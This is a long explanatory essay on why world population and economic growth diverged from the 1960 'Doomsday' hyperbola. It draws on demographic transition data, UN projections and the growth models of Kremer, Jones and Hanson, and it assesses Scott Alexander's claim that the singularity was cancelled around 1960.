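Checking whether a limit would also apply to the successor technology can help tell these cases apart in advance. The time needed to travel around the world had fallen from months to a day, and no new vehicle could repeat that change because the earth's size is fixed. The limit on computers, however, depended on the distance between their parts, which engineers could change.

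Whether a curve flattens also depends on whether a successor technology already exists. In April 1965, four months before Platt's article, the engineer Gordon Moore reported that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. Platt could point to nothing similar for travel. He considered plasma and nuclear rockets, but judged that they would not shorten journeys to the planets by much.

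The cost of each further step may be the best guide to whether a curve will flatten. Every new accelerator cost much more than the last, and other scientists were already protesting. Moore, by contrast, expected components to become cheaper as more fitted on a chip, so his customers had a reason to keep paying for the next step.

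## When and why did population leave the curve?

Platt thought that new contraceptives might let world population level off by 2005. The population is still growing, but it left the hyperbola of the 1960 "Doomsday" paper about three decades ago. The table compares the paper's formula with the United Nations' current estimates for the same years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | UN estimate against formula | Formula's average growth per year since the row above | Actual average growth |
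|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 13% above | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.81 | 5.76 | 1% below | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 10% below | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.56 | 7.89 | 70% below | 7.0% | 1.2% |

For about fifteen years after the paper appeared, population grew faster than the formula predicted. According to Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), it reached three billion in 1960 and four billion in 1974. That is an increase of a third in 14 years, when the formula predicted about a quarter.

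World population did not fall below the curve until the mid-1990s. MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) dates this to around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still above the curve in 1994. The difference is trivial, since changing the population estimates by 1 percent moves the date by most of a year. The gap then widened quickly. The world now has around 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula gives that number for 2004.

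### Thirty years ahead of schedule

The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than the total population did. It peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and has mostly fallen since. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising as the population grows, so strictly speaking it ended in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication.

Population nevertheless kept pulling ahead of the formula for another decade, because growth of 2.3 percent a year was far more than the formula needed. The required rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, or only 1.6 percent in 1963. The required rate then rose while the actual rate fell, and they crossed at about 1.9 percent around 1974. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, the Harvard demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) estimated that 4 billion people would become about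 15 billion by 2050 at the current rate. That implies growth of roughly 1.8 percent a year, when the formula already needed almost 2 percent. From then on population lost ground, but its 13 percent lead took about twenty years to disappear.

The formula did not fail in 1961, as some accounts say. The growth rate dipped around 1960, when a famine in China killed tens of millions of people, but it soon recovered and rose to its all-time high. In 1962 Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). He was right that it would fail, but the failure did not show in the population totals for more than thirty years.

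James Serrin, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, was one of two people who checked the formula. His piece "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in *Science* in July 1975. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the formula as on track through 1973, which is fair if it means that population had not fallen behind. Population was well ahead, by nearly twice the original paper's average error of 7 percent. Serrin could not have seen from the 1975 totals that the growth rate had just fallen below the one the formula required.

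Umpleby correctly reported in *Science* in September 1987 that population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". It had reached 5 billion that July, when the formula gave 4.7 billion. But the lead had halved since 1975. According to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), the fifth billion had taken 13 years, or growth of about 1.7 percent a year. By then the formula predicted growth of 2.5 percent. If actual growth had stayed at 1.7 percent, the formula would have overtaken the real population in 1993, almost exactly when it did. The numbers for this calculation were all available in 1987, but comparing totals didn't show that population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted.

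### Fewer deaths, then fewer births

Demographers attribute the rise and fall of the growth rate to the demographic transition, in which a country's death rate falls before its birth rate does.

Before the transition, birth and death rates were both high. Muir (2026), in *Occasional reason to be cheerful*, estimates that between a fifth and a quarter of children in premodern societies died before their first birthday. A similar share of the survivors died before their fifth, and about a tenth of the rest before their twentieth. A baby had a roughly even chance of growing up, so a couple needed about four births to raise two children to adulthood. Large families therefore produced hardly any growth.

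Then food supplies improve, cities get clean water, and doctors learn to prevent or treat infections. More children survive, but parents keep having as many as before. If nine in ten babies grow up instead of five in ten, four births per couple leave 3.6 adults instead of two, and each generation is 80 percent larger than the last. In western Europe the fall in deaths took more than a century. After the Second World War, much of Asia, Africa and Latin America got vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides within a couple of decades. Death rates there fell much faster, which is why the population in the 1960s grew even faster than a hyperbola.

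In the next stage, couples have fewer children. The world average was about five births per woman in the early 1960s. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives an average of 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 now. When nearly all children survive, an average of about 2.1 keeps a population constant in the long run. More than half of all countries are already below that.

Population keeps growing for decades after birth rates begin to fall, because the large generations born during the boom become parents, and even small families then add up to many babies. Demographers call this population momentum. Moffett (1994), in *Population Question Revisited*, reports that the growth rate had dropped but that a young population in poorer countries kept the total rising. At 1994 growth rates, population would have doubled by 2035, whereas the formula gave a date of about 2010. Moffett also reports that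 the United Nations expected several decades of the fastest growth in history, but the yearly increase had already peaked at a little over 90 million people around 1990. It is now about 70 million.

### Why higher incomes stopped producing more children

Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a population's growth rate "reflects in a sense the living standard". This is reasonable for a poor farming society, where the population grows faster after a good harvest because couples marry earlier, mothers are healthier and fewer babies starve.

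Since the 1960s the average person has become much richer, while the population growth rate has more than halved. To explain this, economists usually start with the cost of raising a child. On a small farm, children begin to work early and later support their parents. In a city they need years of schooling before they earn anything, and pensions make parents less dependent on them. A mother who could do paid work also gives up more income by staying at home, so a rise in women's wages makes each child more expensive even as it makes the family richer. Many parents whose grandparents had six children respond by having two and spending more on each.

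If this is right, prosperity began to slow population growth instead of speeding it up. The coalition in the paper's argument could keep getting larger, more skilled and better fed, and its members would have fewer children as a result. No adjustment of the constants in the 1960 equation can reproduce this reversal.

### What brought birth rates down?

Demographers broadly agree about the order of events but still argue about the causes. Modern contraception, which Platt was counting on, seems to be only part of the explanation. The American authorities approved the pill in 1960, a few months before "Doomsday" appeared, and the growth rate peaked three years later, but hardly any women in the fastest-growing countries had access to the pill by then. Birth rates in France had also begun to fall in the late eighteenth century, when couples had to rely on withdrawal, abstinence and late marriage.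 People who want small families can evidently manage without the pill, though better methods do help them. In Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, health workers began taking contraceptives to women's homes in some villages but not others in 1977, and women in the visited villages later had noticeably fewer children.

Women who stay at school longer have fewer children almost everywhere, though part of the reason may be that some families and places favour both schooling and small families. Better child survival should also reduce births, because parents who expect all their children to live do not need to have extra children in case some die. But births sometimes fell first. In England, couples began to have fewer children in the 1870s, about thirty years before infant deaths fell much.

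The effect of state policy is the most disputed, partly because some governments used force. India's government sterilised about eight million people in a single year during the emergency of 1975 to 1977, many of them under pressure or against their will. In China, births per woman fell from nearly six to fewer than three during the 1970s, before the one-child policy was introduced in 1980. An earlier campaign for later marriages and smaller families, often coercive itself, probably accounts for some of that fall. Brazil's birth rate also fell by half between 1960 and 1990, though its government never set out to lower it.

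A new study makes it harder to explain falling birth rates mainly by wealth or education. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick analysed data since 1950 from more than 200 countries and territories. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, *新研究*, 2026), they found that birth rates have lately fallen in poorer countries and among less educated people too, groups that demographers had expected to keep the world average up. Ideas about the right family size may now spread faster than the incomes and schooling that first produced them. That would fit the pattern, but the spread of ideas is much harder to measure than income or schooling.

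### No thermostat

Nobody built the "peoplo-stat" that von Foerster and his coauthors called for. Individual governments ran population programmes, and foreign donors paid for many of them, but no institution set a target for the world or had the power to enforce one. International policy moved away from the idea. The UN Population Division notes that the 1994 population conference affirmed the right of couples and individuals to decide freely how many children to have and when.

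The birth rate fell about as far as the authors had wanted anyway, as hundreds of millions of couples had smaller families without thinking about the world's total population. MacEachern puts today's rate at slightly less than half the 1960 rate. Population is still growing because the death rate has also roughly halved.

### Could anyone have known in 1960?

*Science* returned to the forecast in October 2026 with a Perspective (a short commentary) by Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Slashdot, which quotes the commentary, he considers the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

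The postwar years were exceptional. Death rates had never fallen so fast across so much of the world, and they could not do so again. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought they were extrapolating from two thousand years of population growth, but they depended on the boom more than they realised, because a hyperbola that rises steeply at the end gets most of its apparent urgency from the last few points. The warning about exceptional circumstances is useful only if people can recognise them at the time.

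Some people could foresee that population growth would slow. Demographers had described the transition to lower birth rates before 1950, using the history of Europe. In Japan, births per woman fell from about 4.5 to two in the decade after 1947, which showed that the change could also happen outside the West, and quickly. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was 2 percent too high, while the "Doomsday" formula was 12 percent too high. John Maddox, then the editor of *Nature*, argued in the early 1970s in *The Numbers Game* that social forces would check the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. He already saw signs of this, although world population was still running ahead of the formula's prediction.

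The evidence was mixed. Birth rates in the United States and several other rich countries had risen after the war, and American women in 1960 were having more than three and a half children each, so a sceptic could fairly have asked whether the transition was permanent. Forecasters who looked at births and deaths at least knew to ask this, which they would have had no reason to do from the formula alone.

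### When population may peak

The UN now expects population growth to end. The Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition in October 2026, puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. The central projection has population reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100.

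The UN's forecasters have been moving the expected population peak closer. Voronoi compares their last three editions: in 2019 they expected population to still be growing in 2100, in 2022 they put the peak in 2086, and in 2024 they put it in 2084. Older forecasts have held up surprisingly well. The 1987 article on the fifth billion predicted that growth would take about a hundred years to stop. In Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), the demographer Wolfgang Lutz thought population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years but would probably never double again.

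Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a much earlier and lower peak, of 9 billion in 2056. They estimate that the world average has already dropped to 2.2 births per woman or less. That may be below the replacement rate, which is slightly more than 2.1 worldwide because too many girls in poor countries still die young. They found no country where the long-run decline had clearly stopped, which weakens any projection that assumes birth rates will soon level off. But they too are extending a recent trend into conditions that no society has experienced. Birth rates fell for unexpected reasons, and they could stabilise or recover for equally unexpected ones.

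## Did the end of the population boom also end economic acceleration?

In the 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that smaller families had stopped the world economy from heading towards a singularity. He based it on a conversation with Paul Christiano, whom he credited with most of its good ideas. Alexander called much of the essay very speculative.

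### The loop and how it broke

Alexander's argument runs as follows.

1. Every person has some chance of thinking of something useful, so more people have more ideas.
2. Ideas such as better farming methods raise output.
3. For most of history, extra output fed more children, until people were about as poor as before.
4. The larger population had ideas faster, so the next increase took less time. Population and output both grew hyperbolically.
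5. In the twentieth century, parents began to have fewer children than they could afford. This was the demographic transition, and it meant that extra output no longer produced extra people.
6. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but a tractor doesn't invent anything.
7. Technology and output therefore stopped accelerating around 1960, and the economy settled into growth of about 2 percent a year.

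The essay ends by suggesting that AI could supply the missing researchers.

Alexander attributes the first four steps to von Foerster, but inventors play no part in the "Doomsday" paper. Von Foerster's team argued that people form ever larger coalitions against nature, and then chose a formula. One reader asked in the comments where von Foerster got the idea that more people produce faster technical progress. Others replied that perhaps one person in a million is an inventive genius, or that everybody has the same small chance of a discovery. Both answers are reasonable, but they come from later economics. Kremer (1993) supplies an explicit economic model in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and remarks that von Foerster's team built none because "they were electrical engineers, not economists".

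### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at the same time. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program: a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

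Let N be population, A the level of technology and Y total output. The amount of land is fixed, so

Y = AN^α,

where α (alpha) is between zero and one, because each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/N, or A/N^(1−α). Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below, so income always returns to the same level. If A/N^(1−α) stays constant, then

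growth rate of A = (1 − α) × growth rate of N.

With α at two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people. Since inventions are proportional to population, he also has

growth rate of A = gN,

where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α).

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the blow-up equation with ε = 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had obtained almost the same result from their data but had no explanation for it.

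Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. In his simplest fit, the yearly growth rate rises by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. The last column below gives the growth rate from that fit.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth from Kremer's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
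| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The model fits well from about 1500 to 1900, and Kremer got similar results with three other sets of population estimates. It fits poorly for 1000 BC, when population was growing about six times as fast as the model implies. By 1980 the growth rate had fallen well below the model's estimate.

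Kremer knew his simple equation leads to infinity. In a fuller version, population needs time to respond to higher income. As technological progress speeds up, births can't keep pace, so income gradually rises above subsistence. He then assumes, as other economists had found, that families become smaller once income is high enough. Population growth eventually falls because people are rich, without famine or overcrowding.

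### Regions that lost touch with one another

A curve that fits world population can't show that larger populations caused faster technological progress, since something else might have sped up both. So Kremer looked for places that had started with similar technology and then lost contact. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population drives invention, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced further by the time Columbus reconnected them.

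By 1500 the larger regions had developed more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the four regions still inhabited would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

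He also used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500. He chose the value of g that made the prediction for the Old World match its actual density, so only the other three rows test the model.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
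| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.03 |

The Americas had about six times as many people as the model predicts. Kremer suggests that errors in the early population figures and the Old World's limited contact across the Sahara may explain part of the gap.

This is better evidence than another fitted curve, but it comes from four regions that differ in much besides size. Eurasia had wheat, cattle and horses, and more than half of Australia is desert. A historian who thought that crops and animals mattered most would expect nearly the same ranking. Kremer's result makes it likely that small, isolated populations invent less, but it can't establish that the number of inventions is proportional to population.

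The model does not imply that populous countries will be the richest in a connected world. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from everywhere.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a break in the trend?

Alexander plotted how long world output took to double at different dates and could not see the Industrial Revolution on the graph. Doubling times kept shrinking. Christiano's explanation is that a population can grow by only a few percent a year, however much food it has. Once technology improved too fast for births to absorb the gains, the surplus went to higher incomes instead of more people. On this view, the Industrial Revolution did not change the trend in total output.

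Kremer's fuller model works in much the same way, so the idea is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. Alexander's output figures come from DeLong (1998), who combined Kremer's population series with rough estimates of early incomes. Alexander admitted that his reading depended on heavily transformed graphs and on ignoring many outliers. Readers objected to his horizontal axis and to missing data points, and he answered the objection about the axis with a graph by Christiano that doesn't use dates. Britain's output fits a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850. Alexander argues that repeated plagues before then had kept the population down and left each survivor with more land.

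Statistical tests do not settle the question. Kremer found no break in population growth in 1800 when he used all his data, but he could find one if he left out the data after 1960. Yakovenko's sudden fourfold jump in the growth rate around 1700 does not appear in Kremer's figures. In those, population grew by 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century and 0.33 percent a year in the early eighteenth.

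Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, simulated the whole of economic history with a similar loop in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). In his summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he treats the loop as essential, but says that arguably the most important factor in the change to modern growth was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors. If he is right, population alone would not have kept the economy accelerating, because societies also had to make inventing profitable.

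### Why more people did not mean faster growth

Alexander's last step has a gap, because world population kept growing after 1960. It is now about 2.7 times as large, so in Kremer's simple model technology should be improving 2.7 times as fast. A commenter on the essay noticed a version of this problem. If population grows exponentially and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, that growth rate will also grow exponentially. Technology would never reach infinity by any particular date, but it would accelerate dramatically, whereas Alexander's graph goes flat.

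Economists had run into the same problem in the early 1990s. In their idea-based growth models, people produce ideas and ideas raise output. In the best-known of these models, by Paul Romer, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this conflicted with the record of the industrial countries. In a companion paper, Jones (1995) compared the rapid exponential growth in the number of scientists and engineers with economic growth rates, which showed no such trend. The number of researchers in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not increased.

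Jones's remedy was to let ideas become harder to find. In the notation he later adopted, with R for the number of researchers and δ (delta) for a constant,

growth rate of A = δR / A^β.

If β (beta) is zero, this is Romer's model, and a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If β is above zero, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. For the growth rate to stay the same, R must rise in step with A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology therefore settles down to

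growth rate of A = n / β.

In this model, exponential growth in the number of researchers leads to exponential growth in technology in the long run. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that Kremer's evidence from before the twentieth century is consistent with both this model and Romer's.

That fact repairs Alexander's argument. Suppose births still follow income, as they did for most of history. Putting Jones's equation into Kremer's model gives

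growth rate of N ∝ N^(1 − β(1−α)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With α at two-thirds, the power is above zero whenever β is less than 3, and any such power leads to a singularity. Now suppose parents stop having more children when they become richer. Population growth no longer responds to technology, and the same research equation gives steady exponential growth instead. A change in how families respond to income can therefore be enough to turn a hyperbola into an exponential, even if nothing about research changes.

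It matters, though, how quickly ideas become harder to find.

### Running faster to stay in place

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In their best-known case, computer chips, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate was constant, research productivity fell by the same factor.

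In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. Bloom and colleagues, quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*, estimate that research productivity falls by half every 13 years. At that rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

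Jones converts these findings into values of β. For chips, β is about 0.2, so each doubling takes only 15 percent more research than the last. Research productivity for chips still fell a lot because there were so many doublings. For the whole economy, β is about 3, so each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research as the one before. For corn and soybean yields, β is around 6 or 7, so each doubling takes at least 64 times as much.

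A β of 3 is a problem for Alexander's argument because it makes the power of N in the combined equation zero when land's share of income, 1 − α, is a third. The loop would then produce only exponential growth even if births still followed income, so there would have been no singularity to cancel. Growth is hyperbolic again if land's share is smaller. With capital included and land's share at a tenth, the power is 0.7. It is also unclear whether ideas were as hard to find in the Middle Ages as they are now. Kremer estimated the power at between about 0.9 and 1.4, using data going back a million years.

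Some economists explain the same facts differently. In Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, a bigger economy supports more kinds of product, and the extra researchers spread out among them. The number working on each product stays the same, so growth does too, and it could continue even with a constant population. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, growth accelerates again, and if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth. The results for chips and crops also count against Young's explanation, because research productivity fell within single products, where spreading out can't be the cause. But one later comparison found that models of Young's kind predict American productivity somewhat better than Jones's, so the question remains open.

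### Why growth did not collapse

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, although growth might be expected to have slowed sharply if ideas get harder to find and population growth has halved.

Jones attributes this to changes that can't continue indefinitely. A growing share of workers went into research, first in America and Europe and later in Asia. People stayed in school longer. Employers made better use of talent. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 the share had fallen to 62 percent. Jones and three colleagues estimate that such changes across all occupations account for 20 to 40 percent of the growth in American output per person over those fifty years.

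In an earlier calculation for 1950 to 1993, Jones attributed about 50 percent of American economic growth to the rising share of researchers worldwide, 30 percent to education, and only 10 to 20 percent to population growth in the countries that produce ideas. In 2022 he made a similar estimate of population's contribution since 1950, about 20 percent.

Countries kept growth at the steady rate that Alexander describes by moving people into research about as fast as research became harder.

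### Do the dates fit?

World population growth peaked in 1963. Gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy, grew fastest between about 1960 and 1973, with peaks of around 6.5 percent in 1964 and 1973. Income per person also grew fastest in this period. This appears to agree well with Alexander's date. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates separate output growth into population growth and growth in income per person.

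| Period | Population, growth per year | Income per person, growth per year | World output, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1973–1998 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Growth of world output fell by 1.9 percentage points after 1973. Slower population growth directly accounts for less than 0.3 points of that fall, and the rest came from slower growth in income per person. Alexander's explanation therefore depends on an indirect effect, in which fewer people have fewer ideas.

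That route is too slow to explain the slowdown. Fewer births in 1965 could not have reduced the number of researchers before the late 1980s, but economic growth had slowed by the mid-1970s. At that time the large generation born after the war was just starting work, and the number of researchers was still rising. Most of the world's population growth was also in countries that then had few universities. Alexander noted that most inventions come from a few rich countries, whose population growth had slowed earlier, but this makes a worldwide turning point in 1960 harder to explain.

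The leading economies had stopped accelerating long before the population boom ended. According to Kremer, annual growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent during the nineteenth century. In the United States it has stayed near 2 percent since. World growth continued to speed up after that, largely because more countries industrialised by copying methods already invented elsewhere.

The postwar population boom did not follow the essay's loop either, because it came mainly from new medicine in countries whose incomes had hardly risen. One commenter raised a related question, wondering how inventions that prevent deaths compare with those that increase output. The end of the boom is therefore weak evidence of whether more food was still leading to more ideas, and more ideas to more food.

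### Other explanations for the 1970s

Much of the slowdown was a return to normal after a boom. Between 1950 and 1973, income per person grew by about 4 percent a year in western Europe and 8 percent in Japan, as both rebuilt after the war and adopted American technology. Their growth slowed as they ran out of technology to copy. Maddison's figure for growth in income per person after 1973 is the same as for 1870 to 1913, as one would expect if the boom was temporary.

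Catching up can't explain the slowdown in the United States, which had nobody to copy. Growth in American output per hour fell from about 2.8 percent a year before 1973 to about 1.5 percent in the following two decades. Many people blamed oil prices, which roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, but productivity growth did not recover for another ten years after oil prices collapsed in 1986. American spending on research also failed to keep up with inflation for most of the decade after 1969. Because research usually takes years to affect output, this can explain a long slowdown better than a sudden one.

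The economist Robert Gordon argues that the century before 1970 was exceptional. Electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics could each transform a household only once, and by then most homes in rich countries had them. This fits well with the decline in research productivity that Jones describes, and with John Platt's claim in 1965 that further technical gains would matter less. But computers and the internet brought American productivity growth nearly back to its old rate between 1995 and 2004, which fits Gordon's argument less well.

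World economic growth also revived. The debt crisis in Latin America and the collapse of the Soviet economy had slowed it in the 1980s and 1990s. From 2004 to 2007, with China and India growing fast, world output measured at purchasing power parity rose by around 5 percent a year. That was close to the pace of the 1960s, even though population growth had fallen by almost half since then.

Population is thus a poor explanation for the slowdown of the 1970s. It better explains why no later acceleration made up for that slowdown, since if people still had more children as they grew richer, the world would by now have many more potential inventors.

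### What a smaller population would mean

Alexander expected steady growth of about 2 percent from then on, unless something like AI intervened. In Jones's model, growth could be slower. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, calculate that the number of researchers had been growing by 4.2 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61 percent, or 0.38 times as fast. At that ratio, if the share of people doing research stopped rising and their number grew by only 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas would grow by about 0.4 percent a year and take some 180 years to double instead of 43.

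In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones again describes the forces that kept American growth up as inherently temporary, though they may last for some time. China and India still have many talented people who have never had the chance to do research.

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones considers what would happen if world population shrank instead of levelling off, as it would if women everywhere continued to have fewer than two children. In the standard models, new ideas would then arrive too slowly to sustain exponential growth. Living standards would approach a ceiling while the population fell towards zero.

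## Was there ever a single accelerating trend in history?

Kremer's model and Alexander's essay both start from the idea that growth in world population and output sped up together for thousands of years. If it did, the steadier growth of the past half-century is the exception, and growth might one day return to the accelerating trend. If there was no such trend, the rise of industry may have been a single increase in the growth rate, which gives little reason to expect another.

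### How anyone knows the size of an ancient economy

Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. China and Rome took censuses, but for most other places historians estimate the population from how many people the local kind of farming could feed. Kremer took most of his figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Open Philanthropy quotes their joking admission that they occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

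David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reviewed these sources for his study of long-run growth, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He finds that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but largely because researchers copied or adjusted earlier ones. The database that Yakovenko used for the years before 1800 gives margins of error of 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Some estimates do differ widely. For the time of Christ, Kremer's series has 170 million people, while the United Nations series that Johansen and Sornette used has about 300 million.

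Output is population multiplied by income per person. Angus Maddison estimated income for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, but very little is known about the years between or before. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 prices, for 10,000 BC. To fill the other gaps before 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. As he points out, this makes estimated income fall from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

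DeLong had used another rule, based on the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relation to Kremer's population figures back to a million BC. For the first thousand years AD, his estimates of income per person rise from $404 to $494, whereas Maddison's fall from $467 to $453.

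Both methods calculate most early incomes from population, so early output is not independent evidence that growth accelerated. Output also follows nearly the same curve as population before 1500, because income per person changed little. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population grew about 106-fold and income per person only 1.4-fold.

### The choice of reference year

The graph in Alexander's 2019 essay on Slate Star Codex plots doubling times against years before 2020, with both scales logarithmic. Until about 1960 the points lie close to a straight line. Alexander concluded that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with good data would each have predicted infinite output for the early twenty-first century. He called 2020 "a random year", and he needed a year to count back from because a logarithmic scale can't show zero or negative numbers.

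This can be tested without a reference year. On a hyperbola with ε = 1, each doubling takes half of the time left before the singularity, so a doubling that starts in year t and lasts D years implies a singular date of t + 2D. The table applies this formula to world population, using the dates in Johansen and Sornette and 2022 for the eighth billion.

| Population at the start | Year | Years taken to double | Years it would take on a curve aimed at 2020 | Singular date implied |
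|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | About AD 1 | 1,600 | 1,010 | About 3200 |
| 1 billion | 1804 | 123 | 108 | 2050 |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 47 | 47 | 2021 |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 39 | 30 | 2038 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 48 | 23 | 2070 |

The first row would look like a fairly good fit on a graph like Alexander's, because the axis has to run from decades to many thousands of years, and a doubling time of 1,600 years sits only slightly above one of 1,010. But the date implied by the 1,600-year doubling is nearly 1,200 years too late. If Kremer's estimate of 170 million people in AD 1 is right, population had doubled by about 1150, and the implied date is about 2300. On either estimate, a Roman with perfect data would not have predicted a date in the early twenty-first century.

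This is hard to see on a logarithmic scale, where 2,020 years and 2,220 years are almost the same distance. If Alexander had picked 2220 as his reference year, the Roman point would have moved by only 10 percent, but the point for 1927 would have gone from 93 years before the reference year to 293. A line aimed at 2220 would require population to take 147 years to double from 1927, when it took 47. Only the modern points, therefore, rule out a shift of two centuries. Smaller shifts can still fit. Johansen and Sornette tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 for world output and found all three fitted satisfactorily.

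AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots doubling times against the size of the economy, which needs no reference year. Growth still speeds up enormously as the economy gets larger, so the acceleration does not come from the axis. But different periods imply different dates for a singularity. The figures for roughly AD 1 to 500 point to between 1700 and 2000, those for 500 to 1000 to about 2100, and those for 1300 to 1950 to the late twentieth century.

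Yakovenko avoids the problem by plotting one divided by the population against ordinary calendar years. On this graph, a hyperbola with ε = 1 is a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date. The jump in growth around 1700 appears as a bend to a steeper line. Before 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, with the population doubling about every 1,900 years. On this evidence, population growth did accelerate, but it did not follow a single hyperbola.

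### Growth in steps

The American economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) supposes that a new way of living, or mode, begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own constant rate. It is not noticeable in the total until it has outgrown the older modes. In the 2000 revision, world output is the sum of four modes.

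| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

This four-mode model has an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola Hanson could find has an error of 10 percent and goes to infinity in 2004. But the four-mode model ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each mode, while a hyperbola has three. Hanson also found the third mode hard to interpret. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to match.

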